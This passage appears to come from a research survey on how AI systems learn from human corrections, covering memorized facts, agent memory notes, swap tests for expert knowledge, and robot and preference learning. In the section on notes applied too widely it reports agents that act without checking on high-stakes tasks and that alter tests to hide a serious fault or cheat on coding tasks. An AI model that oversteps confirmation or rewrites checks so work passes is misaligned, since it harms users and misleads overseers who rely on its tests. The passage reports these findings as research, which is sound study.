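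Kaplan and colleagues tested two explanations against each other. If the model is learning to guess, any unknown fact should do about equal harm, since each one rewards an answer the model has no basis for. If new facts disturb old ones, the harm should depend on how much they resemble each other. They taught one copy of a model about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and another about places with random identifiers. With a million facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic. With random identifiers, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale. The difference also counts against a third explanation, that the model runs out of capacity, because a million facts should take up capacity whatever the places are called.

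With 10,000 facts, they made the names less realistic step by step, and the loss fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and finally 2.1. A simple model of memory predicts this order. Let k be the vector by which the network represents a place and u the direction in its output that stands for a country. One training step on a new fact then changes the score of country y for an old place by

η ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

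where η is the size of the step and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first factor is how strongly the step pushes toward country y. The second is the overlap between the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan toward Greece as well, because the network represents the two names similarly, while "Loc_fcfb46ee" has less in common with Milan.

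This isn't quite decisive, because a habit of guessing might also spread by resemblance, to names that sound like towns but not to serial numbers. But such a habit doesn't explain why the model would lose an answer it already had. And when the new names were realistic, the model's internal representations of real places moved about twice as far from where they began.

Evidence from other research is mixed on whether errors after training come from interference or guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on new facts makes a model pay less attention to the key name in a question, and that errors are more likely in questions worded like the training ones. Both findings fit interference. But when a whole type of knowledge was new to the model, the errors were severe even on unrelated questions, which fits guessing at least as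 well.

Each explanation may be right about different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before, so their results are little evidence of how it handles questions it never could answer, where a habit of guessing would matter most.

The remedies overlap too. Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" would work under either explanation, because it neither rewards a guess nor adds a new fact. Gekhman and colleagues did this in a training set where the model didn't know half the facts. The model then answered 22% of test questions wrongly instead of 57%, though its right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. Further training no longer made its answers less accurate.

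If the new facts are worth keeping, Kaplan and colleagues recommend saving a copy of the model early in training and penalizing later versions for departing from its predictions:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(saved model's predictions ‖ current predictions)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the network's weights instead didn't achieve this.

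If the new facts are not worth keeping, developers can train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, a model trained this way learned 1% of the unknown facts and still answered 93% of the held-out known ones. This method might suit corrections like the driver's, where memorizing single cases has no benefit, but the tests covered only questions and ordinary instructions.

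### Corrections the model reads

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, store the correction as text, and add it to the model's input when it seems relevant. A language model usually draws more conclusions from text in its input than from text it was trained on.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared putting data in a model's input with training the model on the same data. One dataset described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave a description and asked the model to pick the matching name from four. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) was right almost every time with the whole dataset in its input. After training on the dataset, it was almost never right, far worse than guessing, because it preferred names that had come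 after descriptions in its training data.

The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge about made-up animals and objects. The trained model could reverse some of these facts, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. The gap was also smaller when the data gave only one fact about a category, because reading the data then helped very little.

Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a model read the training data and add the conclusions it drew to that data. Training on the larger set often worked better than having the model read the original data. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) narrowed the gap in another way, by training models to reason before they answered. This helped with the celebrities, though reading the data still worked best. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes that a model learn general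 patterns through training and look up particular past episodes when it needs them.

Suppose the driver reports that the bridge on the short road is down. A planner that reads this can work out that trips back from the village and trips to the farm beyond it are also affected. A planner that only trained on the report might change only its route to the village. But if the log records only a detour, the planner can't reason about the bridge, so reading the log is no better than training on it.

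In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested whether AI agents doing financial analysis and customer support followed earlier corrections. In their 71 scenarios, a person typically corrects the agent's work on one company, and the agent is then tested on another. Agents followed the corrections 10% of the time with no memory and 55% of the time when they could search their old logs. They followed them 95% of the time when another model had turned the corrections into short commands and the system showed each command at the step where it applied.

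Eight of the scenarios test whether the agent applies a correction only where it belongs, for instance only to the person who gave it. An agent with no memory scored 50% on these, and three of the four existing memory systems tested scored lower. The new system scored 96%. The same team built the benchmark, the new system and some of the rival versions, so the size of the new system's lead may not hold elsewhere. Who designed the test matters less for the finding that a stored correction can make an agent perform worse than having no memory.

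### Notes applied too widely

Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, built tasks where a familiar correction is wrong. Suppose an agent once searched a database for people over 18 when the request was for people aged at least 18, and it stored the fix. If the next request is for people strictly over 18, the fix causes the very sort of error it was meant to prevent. Their system stores the conditions under which each correction applies and checks them against the new request. On these look-alike tasks, it used its memory harmfully 11.8% of the time. Without the stored conditions, the figure was 34.2%. (The corrections came from automatic tests and not from people, which made it easier to know what the conditions were.)

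Agents that write their own notes often leave out the conditions under which a correction applies. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. One agent noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model compared 599 such notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader.

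The researchers then gave the agents new tasks with much more at stake, where a quick check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in less than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The agent makes a writing error if its note covers situations in which the original conversation doesn't justify the behavior, and a reading error if it acts on the note in a situation the note doesn't cover. A full transcript of the conversation has the right scope by definition, so any harm from it comes from reading errors. Given only transcripts, the same two models acted without checking in 10% to 60% of cases, so better notes would solve only part of the problem.

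Another of their experiments is closer to a correction with a missing reason. In ten sessions, an agent worked on correct programs that failed an outdated test, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents wrote notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". In the cases that followed, the test was right and the program had a fault, sometimes a serious one, such as giving administrator rights to unknown users. In 82% of cases with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 3% of cases with no memory and 1% with the full transcripts. The transcripts included the reason the earlier tests were wrong, which was missing from notes that recorded only the repair.

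These findings are in tension with those of Vahdat and Vaezipoor, whose agents followed short commands more reliably than descriptions of past events. A command that agents follow more reliably also does more harm when it is too broad. Stronger models don't consistently avoid the problem. On a separate benchmark of impossible coding tasks, the notes raised the rate of cheating from 29% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 18% to 19% for the more capable Claude Fable 5.

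Notes can also cause other errors. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives examples of agents that apply one user's preferences to a decision shared with other people. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent's rewritten notes included advice to use a lighter or an oven for any task that involved changing a substance's state, although some of those tasks required freezing it.

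If the delivery planner kept notes, it might write "take the detour to the village" after the first washout. That note is too broad, and the planner would choose a different route from the driver on 70% of later trips. The note would still save time on average, but only because a washout causes such a long delay. If the delay were short enough, following the note would make trips longer on average.

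A reason stated with a correction can supply a condition that gives the correction exactly the right scope, such as "Take the detour if the short road is washed out." In the database example, the agent can check the condition by reading the request. The planner's inputs don't show whether the road is washed out, so even with a perfect note it must guess unless it can ask someone.

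## Telling outside information from error

In the example so far, the driver has always been right about the short road. A company that has only the log can't assume this, because a driver who detours at random on 30% of trips would leave the same log. The planner can learn only from informed detours, which show that its inputs lack something important.

The two drivers differ only in whether their detours match the state of the road. To tell them apart, the company needs a record, perhaps kept by the council, of what the road was like on each trip. The record must not depend on which way the driver went.

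### Swapping the driver's choices

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Let X be the visible inputs, Ŷ the expert's judgement and Y the outcome. The test starts from the hypothesis that the expert adds nothing:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that the expert's judgement doesn't help us predict the outcome once we know the inputs. The hypothesis is false only if some hidden variable affects both the judgement and the outcome. Some hidden variables affect only the judgement. For example, Alur and colleagues cite a finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. The football result isn't in the case file and it influences the judge, but it is unrelated to the defendant, so the test treats its effect as noise.

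If two trips have identical inputs and the driver knows nothing beyond them, which choice went with which trip is down to chance, so swapping the choices should not add mistakes on average. If the driver does know something more, a swap should usually add mistakes. In the six such pairs below, a choice is a mistake if it means detouring around a clear road or driving into a washout.

| Pair | State of the short road | Driver's choices | Mistakes | Mistakes after a swap |
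|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washed out, clear | Detour, short road | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Clear, washed out | Short road, detour | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Clear, clear | Short road, detour | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Washed out, clear | Detour, short road | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Washed out, clear | Detour, detour | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Clear, washed out | Short road, detour | 0 | 2 |

A swap makes no difference in pair 3, where the road was the same on both trips, or in pair 5, where the driver made the same choice twice, so only the other four pairs can change the result. The test swaps each pair with probability 1/2, then counts the mistakes. The total stays at the driver's two only if none of these four pairs is swapped, which has a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. Adding another pair of the same kind would bring this down to 3%. If the driver had instead got both trips wrong in that extra pair, random swapping would do at least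 as well as the driver 19% of the time, which is weak evidence of knowledge.

With more pairs, a computer makes many randomly swapped copies of the data and reports the share that do at least as well as the original. Alur and colleagues break ties at random, so their version is slightly less strict. The test doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks.

The outcome must not depend on the expert's choice. Suppose the company had no council records and used "the trip took more than 15 minutes" as the outcome. On a road that never floods, a driver who detours at random would seem to predict floods perfectly, because every detour takes 20 minutes and every trip on the short road takes 10.

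### Less accurate but better informed

Comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's can miss outside information, because an expert can know more and still be wrong more often. Suppose a nervous driver hears about every washout but also detours on half of the clear days. This driver judges the road correctly on 65% of trips, while a program that always predicts a clear road is right on 70%. Yet the short road is certain to be clear whenever the driver takes it, whereas the program's prediction can be wrong. The driver's trips average 16.5 minutes, compared with 20 for the best planner without the driver's knowledge.

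Alur and colleagues give a numerical example. The outcome is Y = X + U plus random noise, where X ranges evenly from −2 to 2, U ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. An algorithm given only X predicts X, with an average squared error of 1.33 (1 from the noise and a third from the variation in U). The expert sees both variables but uses only their signs, adding 1 for each positive variable and subtracting 1 for each negative one. The expert's predictions also include some random noise of their own. Their error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's, and is still 1.92 after the best possible rescaling.

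The swap test still detected the expert's use of U in 94% of simulated datasets. With cases matched on U as well as X, so that nothing was hidden, the test raised a false alarm in only 3%. A company that dismissed this expert for being less accurate would lose information that no algorithm could extract from X.

### Bleeding patients who look the same

Emergency physicians are rather like the nervous driver. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients, including the 2,893 bleeding patients mentioned at the start. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates the patients' risk, has nine inputs, including blood pressure, hemoglobin and fainting. A physician who talks to the patient might also learn something the score leaves out, such as that the patient takes blood thinners.

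The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. It counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
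|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score, admitting above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score, admitting above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score makes the correct decision much more often than the physicians do. To test whether the physicians knew anything beyond the score's nine inputs, the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine. In 42 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added two mistakes, and in two pairs it would have removed two. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of mistakes, often because physicians had admitted both patients. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 42 to 2 would be less than one in ten billion.

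The result also doesn't depend on whether a needless admission is worse than a dangerous discharge. Each swap that matters adds one mistake of each kind or removes one of each, so weighting one kind more heavily doesn't change whether the swaps help or hurt.

The score rounds readings such as blood pressure into a few bands, so part of the physicians' advantage could have come from the exact readings rather than from outside information. When the researchers matched patients on the exact readings instead, no two were identical, but among the 1,000 closest pairs the split was still 36 to 6.

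More seriously, admission may affect the recorded outcome. An admitted patient can receive urgent treatment even though a similar patient at home would recover without it, and a discharged patient who returns to a different hospital system counts as having done well. Both effects make physicians look better informed than they are. The researchers argue that the first is limited because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment. That is reasonable, but the specialist sees only admitted patients.

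### When matches run out

The test needs pairs that match closely, and these become rare as the number of inputs grows. Alur and colleagues simulated the effect of having fewer pairs, with every pair informative. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection. In the hospital data, by contrast, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, so a test that finds nothing may have had too few informative pairs.

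Accepting looser matches creates the opposite problem. Suppose the company pairs a rainy trip with a dry one, and the driver detours when it rains. Swapping the choices would add mistakes even if the driver knew only the weather forecast, which the planner also has. In another simulation, the expert used only three visible inputs, but when the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test falsely detected outside information every time.

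Their theoretical guarantee is useful only when the matches are nearly perfect. With L pairs, bad matching adds at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L to the chance of a false alarm, where ε is how far the true odds in the worst pair are from 50/50. If those odds are 51 to 49, ε is 0.01, and with 100 pairs the limit is 63%, though the actual added risk may be much lower.

The test also doesn't show which corrections to trust. Finding the types of patients for whom physicians know best would require testing each of the 669 groups of matching patients separately. Most of these groups are tiny, and luck alone would produce many apparent successes.

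### Cases no available model can tell apart

The solution that Alur and colleagues proposed in 2024 was to group patients who differ on paper but whom no model in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. If F is the class of models that a developer could realistically use, a set of cases S is *indistinguishable* to F when

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every f in F

where α is a small number. In other words, within the set, no available model's predictions have more than a weak relationship with the outcome. The method divides all the cases into sets like this, then checks whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome within each one.

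If it does, combining the two improves predictions. Within each set, the developer fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. Alur and colleagues prove that

error with the expert ≤ error of any model in F − 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

where both errors are average squared errors within the set. The factor of 4 comes from the fact that fitting the line reduces the error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ), and a judgement between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼.

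For the hospital data, F consisted of decision trees that use at most three yes-or-no questions about a patient. The researchers built seven groups from 2,893 patients and tested them on the other 724. Physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes in some of the groups. But adding those decisions reduced the squared error, averaged over all patients, only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

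The physicians' knowledge may be more useful in some groups than in others. One policy consulted them only about the group where their judgement helped most and made the same decision for everyone within each other group. It automated 86% of decisions and cut admissions among patients who would have been fine at home from 77% to 54%. It still admitted 97.4% of the patients with bad outcomes, but this is below the minimum of 99% in clinical guidelines. The researchers compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the figures for the most attractive ones are probably somewhat optimistic.

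The grouping brings back the earlier ambiguity, because an expert who beats every model in F may only be using a pattern in X that those models can't express. Suppose the planner's inputs show whether each of two sluice gates is open, and the road floods when exactly one of them is. Each gate is open half the time, independently of the other. Whether a given gate is open or closed, the road floods on half the trips, so for models that can use only one gate at a time, all the trips belong to a single indistinguishable set. A driver who knows the rule is always right, and the covariance between the driver's judgement and the flooding is 0.25. By the formula, consulting the driver reduces the squared error by 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which is the entire error.

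A model that could combine the two gates would not need this driver, who only appears to have private knowledge. Any two trips with the same gate settings have the same road conditions, so when trips are matched on both gates, the swap test shows no advantage for the driver. If an advantage had remained after exact matching, a better model of the same inputs couldn't have reproduced it, and the company would have needed a new source of information. In practice, developers with enough data can approach this stricter test by repeating the method with richer classes of models.

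### When only some outcomes are visible

Without the council's records, the company would learn whether the short road was flooded only when a van took it. A superstitious driver who detours at random around a road that never floods would then leave the same records as the well-informed driver. Both would show 10-minute trips on the short road and 20-minute detours, and the company would not know whether the short road was flooded on the detour days.

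Comparing several drivers can fill this gap if the company assigns trips at random. Suppose one driver always takes the short road and finds it flooded 30% of the time. The road must be flooded on about 30% of everyone's trips. Another driver detours on 30% of trips and meets a flood on 15% of the rest. Those floods make up 0.7 × 0.15 = 10.5% of this driver's trips, so floods avoided by detouring must make up about another 19.5%. About 19.5 / 30 = 65% of the detours therefore avoided a flood, compared with 30% for someone guessing.

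The same problem arises with bail decisions. A judge sees an algorithm's risk score and decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the defendant goes free, the court learns whether they miss a hearing or face a new arrest, but no one finds out what a detained defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues studied a large American city that assigned cases to judges almost at random. Because some judges release many more people than others, they could measure how released defendants' behavior changed as release rates rose, and extend that trend to estimate how all defendants below a given risk score would have behaved if released.

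They then compared each judge's record with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. This prevents strict judges from looking skilled merely because they release fewer people. Differences in standards are also less of a problem than usual, because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random, but the top 10% did better than the algorithm.

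Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so it was impossible to tell from the overrides alone who knew more. Angelova and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the visible information. Such a model leaves out both the judges' private information and their random inconsistency. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they had useful private information. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

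A model that averages over a hidden reason can therefore do better than the person it learned from when the reason is noise, although the same averaging makes the delivery planner lose time when the reason is a washout.

Another approach is to study cases where the algorithm is known to be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-maltreatment hotline where the system had miscalculated some of the risk scores. Workers were more likely to override those scores than the correct ones, so their overrides weren't random. But they could have noticed the errors from facts that a correct score would have included, so this isn't clear evidence of outside information. Evidence from hiring is less encouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who overrode an algorithm more often ended up with worse hires.

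### Useful mistakes

Even a mistaken override can be valuable if it reveals an outcome that nobody would otherwise have seen. Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) make this argument in *Error in the Loop* about algorithms that decide who receives parole, credit or a university place. Developers see later outcomes only for the people such an algorithm accepts, and retraining it on those people alone can make it much less accurate. They gain a new kind of case to learn from when a human accepts someone the algorithm would have rejected, but lose a case when a human rejects someone it would have accepted.

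Copus and colleagues simulated overrides using data on parole, credit and law school admissions. In all three, overriding rejections made the new data significantly more useful for prediction. They therefore propose letting people override only the algorithm's rejections, which are also the decisions the public most wants humans to oversee.

Suppose the delivery planner has learned to take the detour every time, and the council then repairs the short road. The planner would keep losing 10 minutes a trip, because no van would try the repaired road. If a driver took the short road out of impatience, the trip would provide its new travel time, which is useful whether or not the driver had a good reason. But training the planner to copy that driver would mean copying a choice made without any knowledge of the road.

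A well-informed override can be more misleading than a careless one about how an option usually turns out. A driver who takes the short road only when it is clear never reports a flood. A careless driver sometimes does, so the careless driver's reports give a fairer picture of the road. The benefits in the simulations may therefore not fully carry over to people whose overrides depend on what they know.

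### When there are no outcomes

Many corrections can't be checked against an outcome. If a person pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry a cup closer to the table, nothing that happens later shows whether they were right.

Agreement between people is some evidence that they are acting on outside information. If two drivers each detour independently at random on 30% of days, both will detour on only 9% of days. If both know about the washouts, both will detour on 30%. But agreement shows only that they are responding to the same thing, which could be a false rumor. Similarly, two judges who follow the same football team might become harsh on the same day. Recorded outcomes have the same weakness if the people who record them share the expert's bias. If the council based its records on the same rumor, the swap test would wrongly classify the rumor as knowledge.

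Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, took a different approach, in which the robot estimates how well it can explain a correction before learning from it. Their robot arm scores each possible path by a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance from the table. A person's corrections reveal the weights. The robot assumes that the probability of a human action u is proportional to

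exp(−β · C(u))

where C(u) is the cost of the resulting path under a given set of weights. When β is zero, the person acts at random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks a low-cost action. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it, and if it is low for every set of weights, the robot's features don't explain what the person did.

For a push during a task, they derive a simple estimate:

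β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which a push can vary, and λ is the weight on human effort. The denominator measures wasted effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and height is the only feature the robot knows. A push of 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways wastes 0.01, so β̂ is 100. A push of 0.1 down and 1 sideways wastes 1, so β̂ is 1. The person who made the second push probably wanted something other than a lower cup.

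The robot then updates its weights θ by

θ_new = θ − α · p · (change in the known features)

where α is the learning rate and p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. Previous methods in effect set p to 1 every time. When p is near zero, the robot learns almost nothing.

In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot had a feature for the problem, and the new method did about as well as the old one. In the other half it had no such feature, and the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired movement because it made fewer unwanted changes to other parts of the task. Participants also noticed less unintended learning. But without the feature, the robot still couldn't learn what they were trying to teach, and they didn't rate it as significantly better at understanding or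 completing the task.

The method can fail when corrections made for an outside reason also fit a feature the model has. Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot correctly assigned low confidence to every explanation. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot assigned high confidence to the explanation that people were protecting the laptop. The delivery planner would make the same mistake with the two depots. Detours fit a rule about depot B fairly well, so the company would get no warning that the real reason was missing. The problem gets worse with more flexible models, because they can fit some explanation to almost any single correction.

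Low confidence can also have more than one cause. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula required moving it straight down. As a result, one demonstration wasn't enough to identify the relevant feature clearly, even though the robot's model included it. All 12 demonstrations together were enough. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. In preference data, the explained-variance measure r² also can't separate hidden facts from careless judging.

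One objection to ignoring corrections that the robot's inputs can't explain is that the robot could learn the most from them. A planner that ignored the driver's detours, for example, would keep taking the short road and average 25 minutes. If it instead counted the detours as evidence that the road floods on 30% of days, and knew the travel times, it would always take the detour and average 20 minutes. The objection is weaker for the cup, because a robot that misreads a push changes something the person was happy with, and the person then has to correct that too.

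A system can ignore a correction when choosing its next movement but still keep a record of it. A company could set the unexplained corrections aside, and a cluster of them around one village would be a good reason to look for a missing input. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask what the person meant when its confidence is low. A driver who had just turned onto the detour could answer in a few words.

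## Corrections that come with reasons

A driver who has just turned onto the detour might explain why by saying "it's washed out today" or "this road floods after a thaw", or by tapping the temperature on the planner's screen. Each is a *rationale*, a reason that a person gives along with a correction. The planner should learn something different from each, because the tap points to a part of the input, the remark about thaws states a general rule, and the remark about today reports a fact that is missing from the input.

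### What each remark should change

Suppose the planner's weather data include temperatures, and a quarter of trips follow a thaw. The short road is washed out on 90% of those trips and 10% of the others, so the overall rate is still 30%.

Without a reason, "take the detour" doesn't specify whether the correction covers every trip to the village, every trip on a Tuesday or every trip from this depot. "The road floods after a thaw" gives a condition that the planner can check. If it detours after thaws and takes the short road otherwise, trips after a thaw take 20 minutes and the rest average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15, for an overall average of 16.25. Always taking the detour averages 20, and the driver averages 13. The planner could eventually learn this pattern from a long log, since its inputs include temperature, but with the reason it can use the pattern immediately.

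The remark "It's washed out today" gives the hidden reason, but only for today. The planner should take the detour on this trip, and tomorrow it should be about as likely to try the short road as it was yesterday. If it learned from the remark to always detour, it would waste 10 minutes whenever the road was clear.

Developers who train on such a remark have to decide whether to leave it in the input. If they do, the model can learn to detour when someone reports a washout. If they delete it and keep only the driver's choice, the trip becomes one more unexplained detour to average over. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the same choice for language models. Early studies trained only on the improved answer, while later ones kept the critique in the input so that the model could learn how critiques lead to revisions. (Self-distillation, which the next section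 covers, uses such comments differently.)

The tap on the screen indicates to the planner that temperature matters but, unlike the rule, doesn't specify whether warm or cold weather calls for a detour. The driver also can't tap something that isn't on the screen.

### Highlights

Researchers have trained text classifiers on passages that annotators highlighted since at least 2007. A well-known later method, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), lets people mark what the model should ignore. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) gives the extra term that this adds to the training loss. For one example it is

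Σ_d (m_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

where x_d is one part of the input, p_k is the model's probability for answer k, and m_d is 1 if the person marked that part as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would shift if that part of the input changed slightly, so the penalty pushes the model to ignore the marked parts. If an engineer marked the depot as irrelevant, the planner would stop using it as a proxy for washouts and would have to rely on the weather.

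The gains from highlights have been modest. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that human judges rated a model's explanations as better when it was trained on highlights, but better explanations do not necessarily mean more accurate answers. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, wrote that learning from highlights had "proven elusive in practice". They found that highlights vary in whether they contain enough information to reach the answer, and that the model that best reproduces them is not necessarily the most accurate. Methods that took these findings into account improved accuracy by 3% on a reading-comprehension dataset.

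In a more recent test, a model had to identify from pathology reports where a cancer began. According to *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), adding experts' highlights to the training data helped less than adding more labeled reports. Experts may therefore help more by labeling further reports. In all these experiments the answer was already in the text, so highlights could at best help the model find it sooner.

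### Written reasons for preferences

People who compare two answers can also write down why they prefer one. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added reasons to direct preference optimization by training the model to explain each choice as well as to match it:

loss = preference loss − γ log p(reason | prompt, both answers, which one won)

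Here γ sets how much the reasons count. After training on 3,000 comparisons with this method, the model won about 60% of matchups against the starting model, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training without reasons needed about 9,000 comparisons to do as well. Brief, general reasons such as clarity or directness worked faster than detailed ones, perhaps because they apply to more examples.

But language models wrote these reasons from the prompt, the two answers and the label, so the reasons couldn't include anything that only the human judge knew. The improvement shows that a reason can help a model use the information it has. That helps when a correction depends on a pattern in the input, but not when it depends on something missing from the input, such as a washout.

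Reasons written by people did not help in a similar test. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected about 7,000 comparisons with written justifications. They trained one model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and another to name the better answer straight away. On a standard test of reward models, the model that wrote justifications scored 88.1 and the other 90.0. The model that wrote justifications did slightly better on difficult conversations (82.2 against 80.0) but clearly worse on mathematics and code (84.9 against 90.9). A conventional reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 92.7.

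The result may reflect the model as much as the reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a follow-up, used reinforcement learning to train reward models that write a critique before giving a score. This failed with an ordinary chat model, and the researchers concluded that the approach needs a model that already reasons before it responds.

Reasons help most clearly when they show which of two visible features a person cares about. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. A reward model could therefore learn color instead of size, so the researchers tested for this by swapping the colors.

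Their method turns the robot's movement into a vector φ and the sentence "the cube is larger" into a vector ψ. It then splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

In training, the part along the reason must account for the preference by itself, and the remainder is pushed to contribute equally to both movements' scores. After the color swap, the reward model ranked 82% of the picking movements correctly, compared with 60% for a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons. Another method, which used the reasons as an additional training target, reached 62%, so how the reasons are used in training matters. The new method still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

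The researchers' software supplied reasons that were always true, and the cube's size was visible to the model. The same training could backfire if the reason were "the road was washed out" and the model's inputs didn't include the state of the road. The model learns for itself which input features to associate with a reason, and it has to derive the preference from those features. In the months when only depot B's road flooded, the depot would fit the corrections well, so the model would learn to treat "from depot B" as the meaning of "washed out".

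### "No, gently"

Corrections in conversation usually give only part of a reason. Someone who watches a robot wipe almonds off a table too hard is more likely to say "no, gently" than "no, wipe almonds gently". The shorter correction conveys what was wrong with the action but omits what about the situation called for gentleness.

*Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) describes a learner that can use both a correction and the reason given with it. In a simplified version of the task, the learner sees a colored shape and chooses the speed, energy and direction of a movement. A simulated teacher, always truthful, says "yes" or corrects it. The learner assumes that a correction is relevant to what it has just done, so from "no, when you see red squares do it gently", it can infer that the shape was a red square and that its movement was not gentle,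 even if it has never encountered the words "red" and "gently" before.

If the teacher says only "no, do it quickly" about a red square, three rules remain possible: speed could be required for red things, for squares, or only for red squares. The learner keeps all three and counts the evidence for each. Its belief in a rule is α / (α + β), where α counts the cases that support the rule and β those that contradict it. (When the learner isn't sure that a shape is red, it adds a fraction instead of a whole count.)

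The planner could treat "no, detour" in the same way. Suppose the driver says this about a trip from depot B after a thaw, and each candidate rule starts with one count for it and one against. "Detour after thaws", "detour from B" and "detour from B after thaws" all rise from 50% to 67%. If the driver then accepts the short road from B on a frosty day, "detour from B" falls back to 50% and the other two stay at 67%. A later detour from depot A after a thaw would raise "detour after thaws" to 75%.

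Over 100 situations, the learner made 5 mistakes on average when the teacher always stated the full rule, while a learner that heard only "yes" or "no" made 10. In a second experiment, where the teacher shortened half of the rules, the averages were 11 and 16, respectively. The second set of tasks was also harder, with random behavior leading to 31 mistakes instead of 16, so the increase from 5 to 11 doesn't measure the effect of vague corrections alone. In both experiments, the learner did worse when it ignored the teacher's "yes". A planner that learns only when drivers object would likewise miss the evidence from trips they accept.

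### Feedback applied too broadly

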